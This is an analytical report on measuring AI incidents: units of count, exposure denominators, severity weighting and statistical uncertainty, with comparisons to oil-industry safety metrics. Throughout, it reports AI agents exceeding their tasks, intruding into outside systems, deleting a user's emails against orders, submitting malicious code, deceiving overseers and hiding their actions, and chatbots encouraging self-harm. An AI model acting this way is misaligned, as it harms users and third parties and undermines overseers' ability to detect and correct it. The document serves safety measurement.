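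The visa applications are just as hard to count. The model filed one form in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the State Department processed none of them (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) traces them all to practice environments that failed to load. They could count as 20 incidents, one for each form; as two, if a single run sent all the August forms; or as one, if incidents are counted by the fault in the test set-up.

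Some organisations count single actions, and their totals can differ enormously depending on which actions they include. The British institute's 17 unsanctioned actions are only the steps that the testers considered out of bounds, while the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face are a reconstruction of everything the agent did. The two figures therefore don't show that the Hugging Face case was a thousand times worse.

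The AI Incident Database, at the other extreme, groups a new case under an existing entry as a "variant" if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. This keeps the collection readable, and a person looking for lessons loses little. But thousands of cases caused by one faulty chatbot update could then appear as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of whether repeated failures are one incident or many among the field's open problems.

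### Recording flaws, episodes and affected parties

Developers do not have to choose a single unit. They can keep three linked records:

- A flaw is a fault in the model, its tools or its set-up that contributed to the event and that someone could correct.
- An episode is one agent run, or one conversation with a chatbot, in which the event happened. Runs that work together on the same target form a single episode.
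- An affected party is a person or organisation whose health, money, data, systems or records the event touched.

Here is how the cases would look, with an invented one for the faulty update:

| | Flaws | Episodes | Affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July findings | 1, later at least 3 | 6 | 3 organisations, plus the owners of 14 other systems |
| Visa applications | 1, if Cross is right | 2 to 20 | 1 |
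| Faulty update to a medical chatbot | 1 | 3,000 | 2,500 |

Engineers need the column of flaws because flaws are what they can repair. Developers can use the episode count to calculate an incident rate, since they also know the total number of runs or conversations. The column of affected parties shows whom the company has to warn. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

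The columns can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot has ten flaws in one year, each appearing in two conversations, and a single flaw the next year that appears in 3,000. The developer can truthfully announce that flaws fell by 90%, even though the number of harmful conversations rose 150-fold.

The oil industry manages with a simpler system. It counts a release that kills 15 people as one Tier 1 event, the same as a release that makes one worker miss a day of work, and records the difference in a separate severity score. People rarely argue about whether a release was one event or several, because it happens at one place and usually comes from one piece of equipment. Copies of an AI model, however, run in thousands of places at once, and a single flaw can produce separate events in all of them. The oil industry's system is still a serious argument against reporting three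 numbers for AI, because one number is easier to explain to a board and gives companies less room to choose the most flattering figure. Regulators or customers can address that risk by insisting on seeing all three.

The flaws column is the weakest. Anthropic's view of the cause changed within six weeks, and even after its longer investigation it could not find a single root cause for the worst of the behaviour. People can also split one fault into almost as many flaws as they like, so a count of flaws should never be used to compare two companies. Within one company, the column is still useful as a list of repairs if staff mark each entry as provisional until they finish investigating it.

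Episodes also lack clear boundaries. OpenAI has said that its agents collaborated in planning the Hugging Face intrusion, so an investigator would have to read the records of many runs to discover that they were part of the same episode. A chatbot's developer often never learns what happened to the user, in which case the accurate entry in the third column is "unknown" rather than zero.

All this record-keeping takes staff time, and a small firm with one customer-service agent may not have enough. A firm that can keep only one record should keep the list of episodes, with the logs attached. It can work out later which episodes had the same cause, but it can't recover the number of episodes from a note that a bug was fixed.

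## Choosing the denominator: incidents per what

A developer that turns its list of harmful episodes into a rate must choose a measure of exposure, and a bad choice can make a worsening system look as if it is improving. Public counts of AI incidents usually come without any exposure figure, so they mix three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

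If each factor rises by half, the count more than triples, although each use is only 50% more dangerous than before.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with money from the UK AI Security Institute to find cases in which AI systems acted against their users' wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype. The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or shock, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model cut 3.4 million posts to 183,420, and a stronger one scored those from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents scoring 5 or more between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. In one, an agent deleted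 or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. People were also talking more about AI misbehaviour, so the researchers compared the rise with the growth in two kinds of post:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
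| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

The number of incidents per filtered post nearly tripled, so more discussion of the subject does not explain the whole rise in incidents. Dividing by posts is only a rough correction, though. If agents did misbehave more, people would have posted more about it, and the division would remove part of a real increase. Users may also have learned to attach better screenshots, in which case more posts would meet the threshold even if the agents had not changed.

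The comparison also doesn't account for how much people used agents. Several popular agent products came out during those five months. If agent use grew 2.9-fold, that and the 1.7-fold growth in posts would explain the entire rise (2.9 × 1.7 ≈ 4.9), even if agents were no more likely to misbehave on a given task than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they cannot rule out greater use or a change in reporting as explanations. To do so, they would need to know how many interactions gave a model the chance to scheme, including those in which it did not, and they cannot get that number from posts on X.

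The apparent trend also depends on the starting month. In August 2026 the observatory announced that incidents had almost doubled in a month. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures as 158 in June and 306 in July (*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026). But July's average of 9.9 a day was about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. The rate reached a record 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. If agent use grew by more than 8% between March and August, there were fewer reported incidents per use at the new record than at the old one.

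Other collections give very different totals for the same summer. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), about half the number the observatory found in July alone. The OECD's monitor records the observatory's entire July figure as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

The OECD offers one denominator, total AI news coverage. On the front page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of that coverage. This share depends on what journalists cover, so it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits, even if AI became no safer.

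### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrow a solution from epidemiologists, who also have to work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. Before counting anything, the analyst writes a question with four parts, which the researchers abbreviate to SORT:

- Subject: who or what is at risk
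- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- Risk event: the harm to count
- Timeframe: the period the count covers

The question then takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject [S] and the opportunity [O] define the exposure, so an analyst who has filled in all four parts has already chosen a denominator.

The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately in each of two periods. Direct measurements are best, such as the crash reports that makers of self-driving cars must file. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to answer. Otherwise, dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per exposure, and the two trends lead to one of four trajectories:

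| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

A case is "unclassifiable" if either trend is too uncertain. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams are both unclassifiable because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attempts go unreported.

### The self-harm case

The researchers' main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a risk event if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

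| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Harmful conversations (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| All such conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Mengesha and colleagues print the last division inverted, as 3/1.7, but their answer of 0.55 is about right. They classify the case as Mitigating because exposure rose while harm per exposure fell. By the estimates, a conversation of this kind was a little over half as likely to go badly as the year before, but 1.6 million more conversations went badly. Someone who looked only at the database would think the problem had become six times worse.

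Nobody counted these conversations. The researchers built the estimates mainly from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, and they had to make several assumptions:

- OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The researchers assumed that this share held throughout both years and treated each such user as one conversation a week.
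- OpenAI also published how often successive models gave "undesired" responses in challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers put the share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
- ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the months between, took 18% of the users to be American, and scaled the result up to include other companies' chatbots.
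- They assumed that both of OpenAI's percentages applied to those other chatbots, although OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years.

For January 2024, these steps give about 34 million weekly users of all chatbots in the United States. Taking 0.15% of that figure gives 51,000 conversations a week, of which 60%, or about 31,000, are harmful.

The harm estimate is therefore the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's share of undesired responses. The ratio of 0.60 for 2024 is OpenAI's 60%, and the fall to 0.33 restates OpenAI's results for its newer models, so it is not independent evidence that chatbots became safer. Both ratios are probably too high, because OpenAI took its percentages from challenging conversations and the researchers applied them to all conversations. An error in the 0.15% would matter less, because if the true share were twice as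 high in both years, harm and exposure would both double and the ratio would stay the same.

The yearly total also rose even though the weekly number of harmful conversations had fallen by the end of 2025. By December 2025 there were about 243 million weekly users, and the same arithmetic with an 8% failure rate gives about 29,000 harmful conversations a week. That is slightly fewer than in January 2024, with seven times as many users. The yearly total rose because of the first seven months of 2025, when use was growing fast and the failure rate was still 60%. Mengesha and colleagues' method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period, as they acknowledge, but a developer with monthly logs could.

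### Conversations, runs, actions and hours

A developer has the logs and can measure exposure directly, but it still has to decide what to divide by.

| Denominator | What the rate describes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User-weeks (one person using the product in one week) | How many people meet a harm in a week | Someone who chats all day counts the same as someone who asks one question |
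| Conversations | How often a conversation goes wrong | A conversation of a thousand messages counts the same as one of two |
| Turns (one message and the reply) | How often a single reply is harmful | Harm can build up over many replies that each look acceptable |
| Agent runs | How often a task goes wrong | Tasks may get longer or harder |
| Agent actions | How often a single step goes wrong | Harmless steps, such as reading a file, swell the total |
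| Hours of autonomous work | How often an unattended agent causes trouble | A faster agent does more in each hour |

User-weeks are a better denominator than turns for self-harm incidents. Some people whose suicides made the news had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages, and a rate per reply would count each death against thousands of replies.

Older industries also have trouble choosing a denominator. Deaths per passenger mile make airlines that fly long routes look safer than they are, because most accidents happen near take-off or landing. The oil industry divides both injuries and process safety events by hours worked, although having more people on site does not make a pipe leak more often. A refinery that halved its workforce by automating its control room would double its process safety event rate even if the number of leaks stayed the same.

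With AI agents, the choice matters most when runs get longer. Here is an invented developer whose agent took on bigger tasks this year:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actions per task | 20 | 200 |
| Hours per task | 0.25 | 1 |
| Incidents | 20 | 100 |
| Incidents per 10,000 actions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 8 | 10 |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 10 |

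Each action is half as likely to cause an incident, but a task now contains ten times as many actions, so the incident rate per task is five times as high. The developer could truthfully advertise a 50% improvement, but a customer deciding whether to leave the agent alone with a task should look at the rate per task.

The customer may still be better off. If one of this year's tasks replaces ten of last year's, the same work would have produced an average of 0.02 incidents last year and produces 0.01 now. Developers should therefore say whether the tasks themselves have changed. They should also publish the average number of actions per task alongside whichever rate they choose, so that readers can convert one rate into the other.

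A good denominator also excludes use in which the incident could not have happened. Anthropic's July review found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or 4.3 per 100,000. An agent cannot break into an outside company without an internet connection, so any offline runs in the total would make the rate understate the risk from connected agents. For incidents in which an agent enters or alters someone else's systems, the denominator should include only runs in which the agent could reach outside systems.

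People outside the company have to find a substitute for exposure, and these substitutes vary a great deal in quality. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the miles driven autonomously in California, which companies report to the state. For deepfakes, it uses the stars given to eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with older stars gradually counting for less. Miles are the better substitute because a car can crash on any of them, while a star shows only that somebody liked the software, not how many deepfakes they made, if any. The paper also adjusts the deepfake count for public attention, using the number of Google searches for the word "deepfake".

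The incidents and the exposure must also come from the same period. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving cars. With the same delay, dividing this month's reports by this month's use would understate the incident rate by about half for a product whose use doubles every six months.

### Totals and high-risk groups

OpenAI's 0.15% of 850 million weekly users is almost 1.3 million people a week. These people show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but ChatGPT has not necessarily harmed them. A health service planning its crisis lines needs this count, while an engineer checking whether a new model is safer needs a rate, so developers should publish both. In the self-harm case, a company reporting only the rate would have announced a large improvement in a year when the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds.

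Companies can reasonably object that totals make popular products look worse. A chatbot with a hundred times as many users as another will probably have more incidents even if it is much safer, and it may be replacing something worse, such as an online forum that encourages self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues agree that a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI prevents. These are good reasons not to rank companies by their totals, but the totals are still just as useful to people who have to deal with the consequences of the incidents.

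An average over all users can also hide rising harm in one group. Most of the well-known suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a role involved teenagers. Many teenagers use services such as Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and tend to agree with the user. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's figures to every service and every age, so their estimate could not have shown a rise in harm among those teenagers. They suggest analysing teenagers or character services separately.

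Suppose a chatbot's developer reviews conversations with users in distress and records how many went badly:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90,000 of 900,000 (10%) | 145,000 of 2,900,000 (5%) |
| Teenagers | 10,000 of 100,000 (10%) | 20,000 of 100,000 (20%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 of 1,000,000 (10%) | 165,000 of 3,000,000 (5.5%) |

The overall rate nearly halves while the rate for teenagers doubles. Adults supplied all the growth in use, so they dominate the average.

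Separate rates have drawbacks. Developers often do not know how old a user is, and finding out may mean collecting data that people would rather not give. Smaller groups also have fewer incidents, so their rates vary more from month to month. A company should name the groups in advance, starting with the people who would be hurt most if something went wrong, because if it picks them after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that improved. Agents that can move money or delete a customer's data should likewise have their own rate, because a combined rate would hide their incidents among millions of runs that only summarise documents.

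## Weighting incidents by severity

The choice of severity weights can determine how systems rank, as it did with the bank's two payment agents. The oil industry has agreed on a common set of points, while AI has several scales that measure different things.

### How the process industries score an accident

Since 2021 the American Petroleum Institute's standard has required companies to report a severity score for Tier 1 events, the worst of its four tiers. CCPS sets out the method in its own guide, which is voluntary. Staff grade the event in five categories and add up the points:

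| | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points | 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | A worker needs more than first aid | A worker misses days of work, or an outsider needs more than first aid | A worker dies, or an outsider goes into hospital | Several workers die, several outsiders go into hospital, or an outsider dies |
| Direct cost of fire or explosion | $100,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | $10 million to $100 million | $100 million or more |
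| Material released in one hour | 1 to 3 times the Tier 1 threshold | 3 to 9 times | 9 to 27 times | 27 times or more |
| Effect on the neighbourhood | Shelter order, road closure or evacuation of under 3 hours | Shelter order or road closure of over 3 hours, or evacuation of 3 to 24 hours | Evacuation of 24 to 48 hours | Evacuation of over 48 hours |
| Environmental damage off site | Costs of $100,000 to $1 million | Costs of $1 million to $10 million, or small-scale harm to wildlife | Costs of $10 million to $100 million, or medium-scale harm to wildlife | Costs of $100 million or more, or large-scale harm to wildlife |

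"Workers" here include contractors. For fires and explosions, staff leave out the release row and score only the other four. Under that rule, no event can score in both the cost row and the release row, so the highest possible score is 108. CCPS gives it as 135, which would require 27 in every row.

The company then divides by hours worked, on the same base as TRIR:

severity rate = (total Tier 1 points × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

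Suppose a refinery's 2,000 workers put in 4 million hours in a year. A fire kills one contractor (9 points), does $12 million of damage (9 points) and leads officials to keep the neighbours indoors for five hours (3 points). The score is 21, and the severity rate is 21 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 1.05. If the only Tier 1 event had been a $100,000 fire that hurt nobody (1 point), the severity rate would have been 0.05. The unweighted rate of Tier 1 events would be 0.05 in both cases.

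The points reflect value judgements that not everyone would share. A neighbour's death counts three times as much as a worker's, and a neighbour's stay in hospital counts as much as a worker's death. In the first row, the 15 deaths at Texas City would score 27, the same as two deaths. Nine accidents that each kept one worker at home for a day would also total 27.

Points also rise at different rates in different rows. Points for a release rise in proportion to the quantity released, but points for cost only triple when the damage rises tenfold. A $100 million fire therefore gets 27 times as many points as a $100,000 fire, although it does a thousand times the damage. The system still works reasonably well because all companies use the same points and staff can look up most of the entries, such as a cost or a number of hours.

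### What the AI scales grade

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rates incidents by the harm they caused. It uses a language model to rate each entry in the AI Incident Database, based on the reports behind it, for 13 kinds of harm on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* notes that "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, and that ratings of single incidents miss harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

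*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an earlier version with ten kinds of harm. The model first listed the harms in an incident, then rated them without seeing the reports' commentary, because that commentary had led it into mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's. MIT now says the tool agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have used the tracker's output to report on trends, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

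A presentation on the website of NIST, the American standards agency, puts numbers on a closely related scale. These are the bands for two kinds of harm in NIST's *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps*:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2, Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
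| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, Severe | 100 to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion |
| 5, Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, grades the agent's conduct instead. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Each case gets separate grades for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it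 down.

These grades do not take harm into account, so an agent that skilfully hid a trivial shortcut would score higher for deception than one that openly deleted a customer's files. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of the 44 cases, so METR believes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Nearly half of the cases come from reports that Anthropic published about its own models, so the collection is not a sound basis for ranking companies.

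*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) also grades conduct, but by fixed rules. A program reads the log of an agent's run and grades its worst action from 0 to 6, based on criteria such as whether the agent went outside its scope or did something irreversible. The most severe grade goes to escalating chains of actions, such as sending private content to an outside address and then deleting the record of the message. In one test, a defence stopped every attack by the usual yes-or-no measure, but the agent still acted outside its scope. Grades from a panel of language models mostly matched the program's, but the panel tended to miss the escalating chains.

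The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) grades the general situation rather than single events, on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, warning signs such as deception appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, people can no longer correct the systems.

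In August 2026 IST placed the summer's breakouts at Level 2. But it also found three warning signs in the British case (deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without permission), and the description of Level 4 includes three or more signs in a single case. It is unclear from the definitions whether a situation must meet all of a level's conditions or only some. A government could still use such levels to decide when to prepare for an emergency, but they cannot serve as weights for one developer's incidents.

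### Why the levels do not add up

Severity levels put incidents in order but don't show how much worse one level is than another. In the financial bands, a level 5 loss is at least ten million times as large as a level 1 loss, yet adding up the level numbers treats five level 1 incidents as equal to one level 5 incident. Weights that grow faster than the level numbers reduce this problem, but they magnify rating errors. If each level weighs ten times as much as the one below, an incident rated two levels too high gets 100 times its proper weight.

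Different kinds of harm also have no common unit. A scam that takes $25.6 million and a suicide that a chatbot encouraged would both be at level 3. Mylius says explicitly that levels are not meant to be equivalent across different kinds of harm. Treating the lower limits of the bands as equivalent would value a death at $1 million at levels 3 and 4 but at $100,000 at level 5. Some harms have no natural number. The scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts a total surveillance state at the same level as more than a million deaths.

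A few extreme events can also dominate the sum. Here are two invented models with the same amount of use:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-level events (weight 1) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Top-level events | 0 | 10 |
| Score if a top-level event weighs 27 | 1,000 | 370 |
| Score if a top-level event weighs 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,100 |

B looks almost three times as safe as A with a weight of 27 and ten times as dangerous with a weight of 1,000. Both weights could come from CCPS's table, where the top column has 27 times the points of the bottom column but starts at 1,000 times the cost. The two systems score the same at a weight of 90, because 100 + 10 × 90 = 1,000, and B ranks as the more dangerous one at any higher weight.

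With the higher weight, ten events supply 99% of B's score, and one more or fewer of them would change it by as much as all of A's events combined. The index is then little more than a count of the worst events, and it will jump from year to year by chance, as any accurate total must if a few disasters cause most of the harm. A lower weight makes the index steadier, but only by playing down the events people most want to prevent.

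### Two attempts with real data

Abraham and colleagues applied severity weights to 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025:

| Level | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

A straight line fitted to the monthly counts showed no clear trend (p = 0.775). The weighted score rose by 0.011 a month (p = 0.078), and chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 8% of the time. The researchers suggest that incidents may have been getting more serious without getting more frequent.

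The researchers also give several reasons for doubt. Because 96% of the incidents fell in the two lowest levels, weighting could make little difference. As a stand-in for severity, the researchers used a field of the MIT tracker that describes impact on national security. As a result, neither the fatal Tesla Autopilot crash of 2016 nor the fatal Uber crash of 2018 counted as Severe. The three incidents in the Substantial group included allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software and a wildfire incident involving the navigation app Waze.

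The result depends heavily on these ratings. Both fatal crashes happened in the first half of the period, and giving each a weight of 50 would turn the rise of 0.011 a month into a fall of about 0.005. The counts may not have been flat, since a different statistical model in the same paper showed a significant increase (p = 0.007). The data are therefore very weak evidence that incidents were becoming more serious.

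In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) try to compare kinds of harm without assuming how far apart the severity levels are. They use the MIT tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents for ten kinds of harm. For each kind, every incident has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm the model inferred from the description.

Their first measure comes from *AI Harmonics* (2025). It plots the levels in order against the cumulative share of incidents and takes the area under the curve, which is larger when more incidents have high ratings. For direct harm, malicious content scores highest, at 0.359, and environmental harm lowest, at 0.250. But the curve places the levels at equal intervals, so the area is just the average rating in another form:

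area = (average rating + 0.5) ÷ 6

The two scores correspond to average ratings of about 1.65 and 1.00. The method therefore still depends on the levels being evenly spaced, which is the assumption it was supposed to avoid.

Economists use the Lorenz curve to show how unequally people share a country's income. The second measure Giudici and colleagues use, the Lorenz zonoid, extends the curve to several measurements at once. They use it to calculate how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five levels in all three ratings together. This time environmental harm ranks first of the ten, at 0.461, and malicious content last, at 0.359.

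Environmental harm ranks first because nearly all 1,498 incidents are at level 1 for it, a level that includes incidents with no environmental harm. If every incident were at level 1, the index would be 0.462. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, but also suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. Following that suggestion would mean starting with the environment, even though the database contains almost no harm to it.

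### One index or a count at each level

Some comparisons don't require any choice of weights. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of the first three levels, the total score can be written as:

score = w₁ × (all incidents) + (w₂ − w₁) × (incidents at level 2 or above) + (w₃ − w₂) × (incidents at level 3 or above) + …

As long as worse levels have larger weights, every term is positive or zero, so a system with fewer incidents overall and fewer at or above each level has the lower score whatever the exact weights. Analysts should check for this before they argue about weights. The check cannot rank Models A and B, because A has more events in total and B has more at the top level. For these models, the most useful figures to publish are the pair of counts and the break-even weight of 90, so that readers can decide whether a top-level event is more than 90 times as bad as a lowest-level one.

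A single index does have the usual advantages of a single number. Separate counts can become unmanageable, since 13 kinds of harm at five severity levels make 65 counts, most of them zero.

A severity-weighted index lets reductions in minor incidents offset a disaster. If a catastrophe has a weight of 27 and a trivial incident has a weight of 1, a developer that prevents 28 trivial incidents and causes one catastrophe improves its score. Few people would accept that trade if they saw the two counts side by side. The oil industry has limited this problem by counting Tier 1 and Tier 2 events separately and using the severity rate only as a supplement within Tier 1. AI developers could similarly report separate counts for three or four severity levels, along with an index whose weights they had published in advance.

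### Harm done and harm that could have happened

Anyone who counts or weights incidents by severity level must first decide whether the level describes what happened or what could have happened. The two choices would give very different grades to the British case, in which a volunteer rejected an agent's malicious code. IST considers it the most concerning of the summer's incidents, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had not anticipated behaviour of that severity. But the case caused no known harm, so it would rank at the bottom of a scale based on actual harm.

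Actual severity is easier to check, and it is the right basis for totaling the harm people have suffered. But it depends partly on luck. If two agents each delete a company's database and only one company has a backup, the harm is very different, even though the engineers have the same fault to fix.

Grading incidents by potential severity reduces the effect of luck but relies more on the reviewer's imagination. A reviewer can imagine how almost any wrong answer about medicine could lead to a death, and a company that wants good figures can dismiss every such scenario as far-fetched. Developers can limit this with a written rule that reviewers assume the last safeguard that worked had failed and change nothing else. Under this rule, the malicious code in the British case would have entered the project, and the grade would depend on how many people would have installed it before someone noticed.

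Measurable proxies for severity also help, such as the quantity released in CCPS's table. For an agent that enters a private system, a developer could record how many people's data it was able to read and whether it could have changed or deleted anything. This information should be in the logs or the system's settings.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) classifies actual harm as an incident, serious incident or disaster, and potential harm as a hazard or serious hazard. Developers should likewise grade each incident separately for actual and potential harm. Averaging the two grades would rank a narrowly avoided disaster alongside a moderate harm that could never have been worse. The grade for potential harm is more useful for deciding what to fix first, and some industrial companies similarly single out minor accidents that could have killed someone. Developers should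 note the system's conduct separately, because an agent that lies to its overseers is a concern even when neither the actual nor the potential harm is large.

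## What a low or zero count can show

A developer that reports its incidents separately by severity will often report zero at the highest level. The system may be safe, the developer may have been lucky so far, or serious incidents may have gone unnoticed. Medical researchers face the same uncertainty when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. A larger trial is less likely to miss a rare side effect by chance, but it can still miss liver damage if the doctors never test for it.

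### Chance in the injury rates of ten companies

Injury statistics are a good test of how much chance matters because companies have collected them for so long. Hallowell and colleagues obtained monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten companies in construction, energy and related industries. The data cover 15 years according to the paper's description of its method, but 17 according to its summary. The paper reports a total of 3.26 trillion hours worked, which must be a mistake, because that would require about 109 million people working full-time for 15 years.

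For each company, the researchers fitted several statistical models to the injury history and kept the best fit. They repeatedly tested how well it predicted data left out of the fitting, and ran simulations to estimate how much of the variation was random. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, so they concluded that TRIR is 96–98% random. A company's past rate became reasonably useful for predicting its future rate only with at least 100 months of data. Over eight years, most companies change their managers' approach, safety programmes and even line of business, so the prediction may come too late to be useful.

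"Random" here means that most companies expect so few injuries in a month that chance affects the count more than any change in safety does. Injuries still have causes, and safety work still matters. A whole industry has many more injuries, and Hallowell and colleagues accept using TRIR to compare industries over long periods.

They also found no association between TRIR and deaths, which fits the experience at Texas City. But deaths are much rarer than recordable injuries, so ten companies may have had too few deaths to reveal a moderate link. In *SAFETY METRICS*, Cooper considers the question open, citing American mining research that used a very large dataset and found that past injury rates did help to predict deaths.

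### Putting a range around a count

When events are rare and independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count. If a company expects λ injuries in some period, the probability of exactly N is:

P(N) = λ^N × e^(−λ) ÷ N!

If injuries happen independently and at a constant average rate, a company that expects one injury in a year of 200,000 working hours has a 37% chance of recording none, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. It could easily go from no injuries one year to two the next without any change in its safety.

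A confidence interval works in the other direction, from the count to the true rates that could plausibly have produced it. Statisticians usually choose a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. These are Hallowell and colleagues' intervals for four companies that all report a TRIR of 1.0:

| Recordable injuries | Hours worked | 95% interval for TRIR |
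|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 5 | 1 million | 0.43 to 2.34 |
| 50 | 10 million | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 250 | 50 million | 0.88 to 1.13 |

A company would need about 300 million hours worked, a year's work for 150,000 people, to justify even one decimal place. The researchers therefore recommend publishing the interval instead of a single figure.

They also compare two imaginary companies, one with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours (a TRIR of 1.4) and the other with 24 in 6 million hours (a TRIR of 0.8). These figures give a client little reason to prefer the larger company, even though the smaller one's TRIR is nearly twice as high. If both had the same true rate, the smaller company would still have at least 7 of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time.

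For rare events, the relative width of the interval depends on the number of incidents and hardly at all on the exposure. Five incidents in a billion conversations leave the same proportional uncertainty as five injuries in a million hours. In both cases, the true rate could be from 0.43 to 2.34 times the measured one. A developer with a very widely used product can therefore still know very little about its rarest harms. If its serious incidents fell from 10 last year to 5 this year with the same amount of use, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 15% of the time.

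### Zero incidents in ten million runs

A count of zero gives no rate to put a range around, but it does give an upper limit. If each run has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of getting through n independent runs without one is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore:

upper bound = 3 ÷ n

After 10 million independent runs without an incident, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the incident rate of about 3 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.3 per million. At that rate, the developer should have expected three incidents and had about a 5% chance of seeing none. If the product then grew to 100 million runs a month, the same rate would mean 30 incidents a month, so the bound may not be reassuring if each incident could shut down a hospital.

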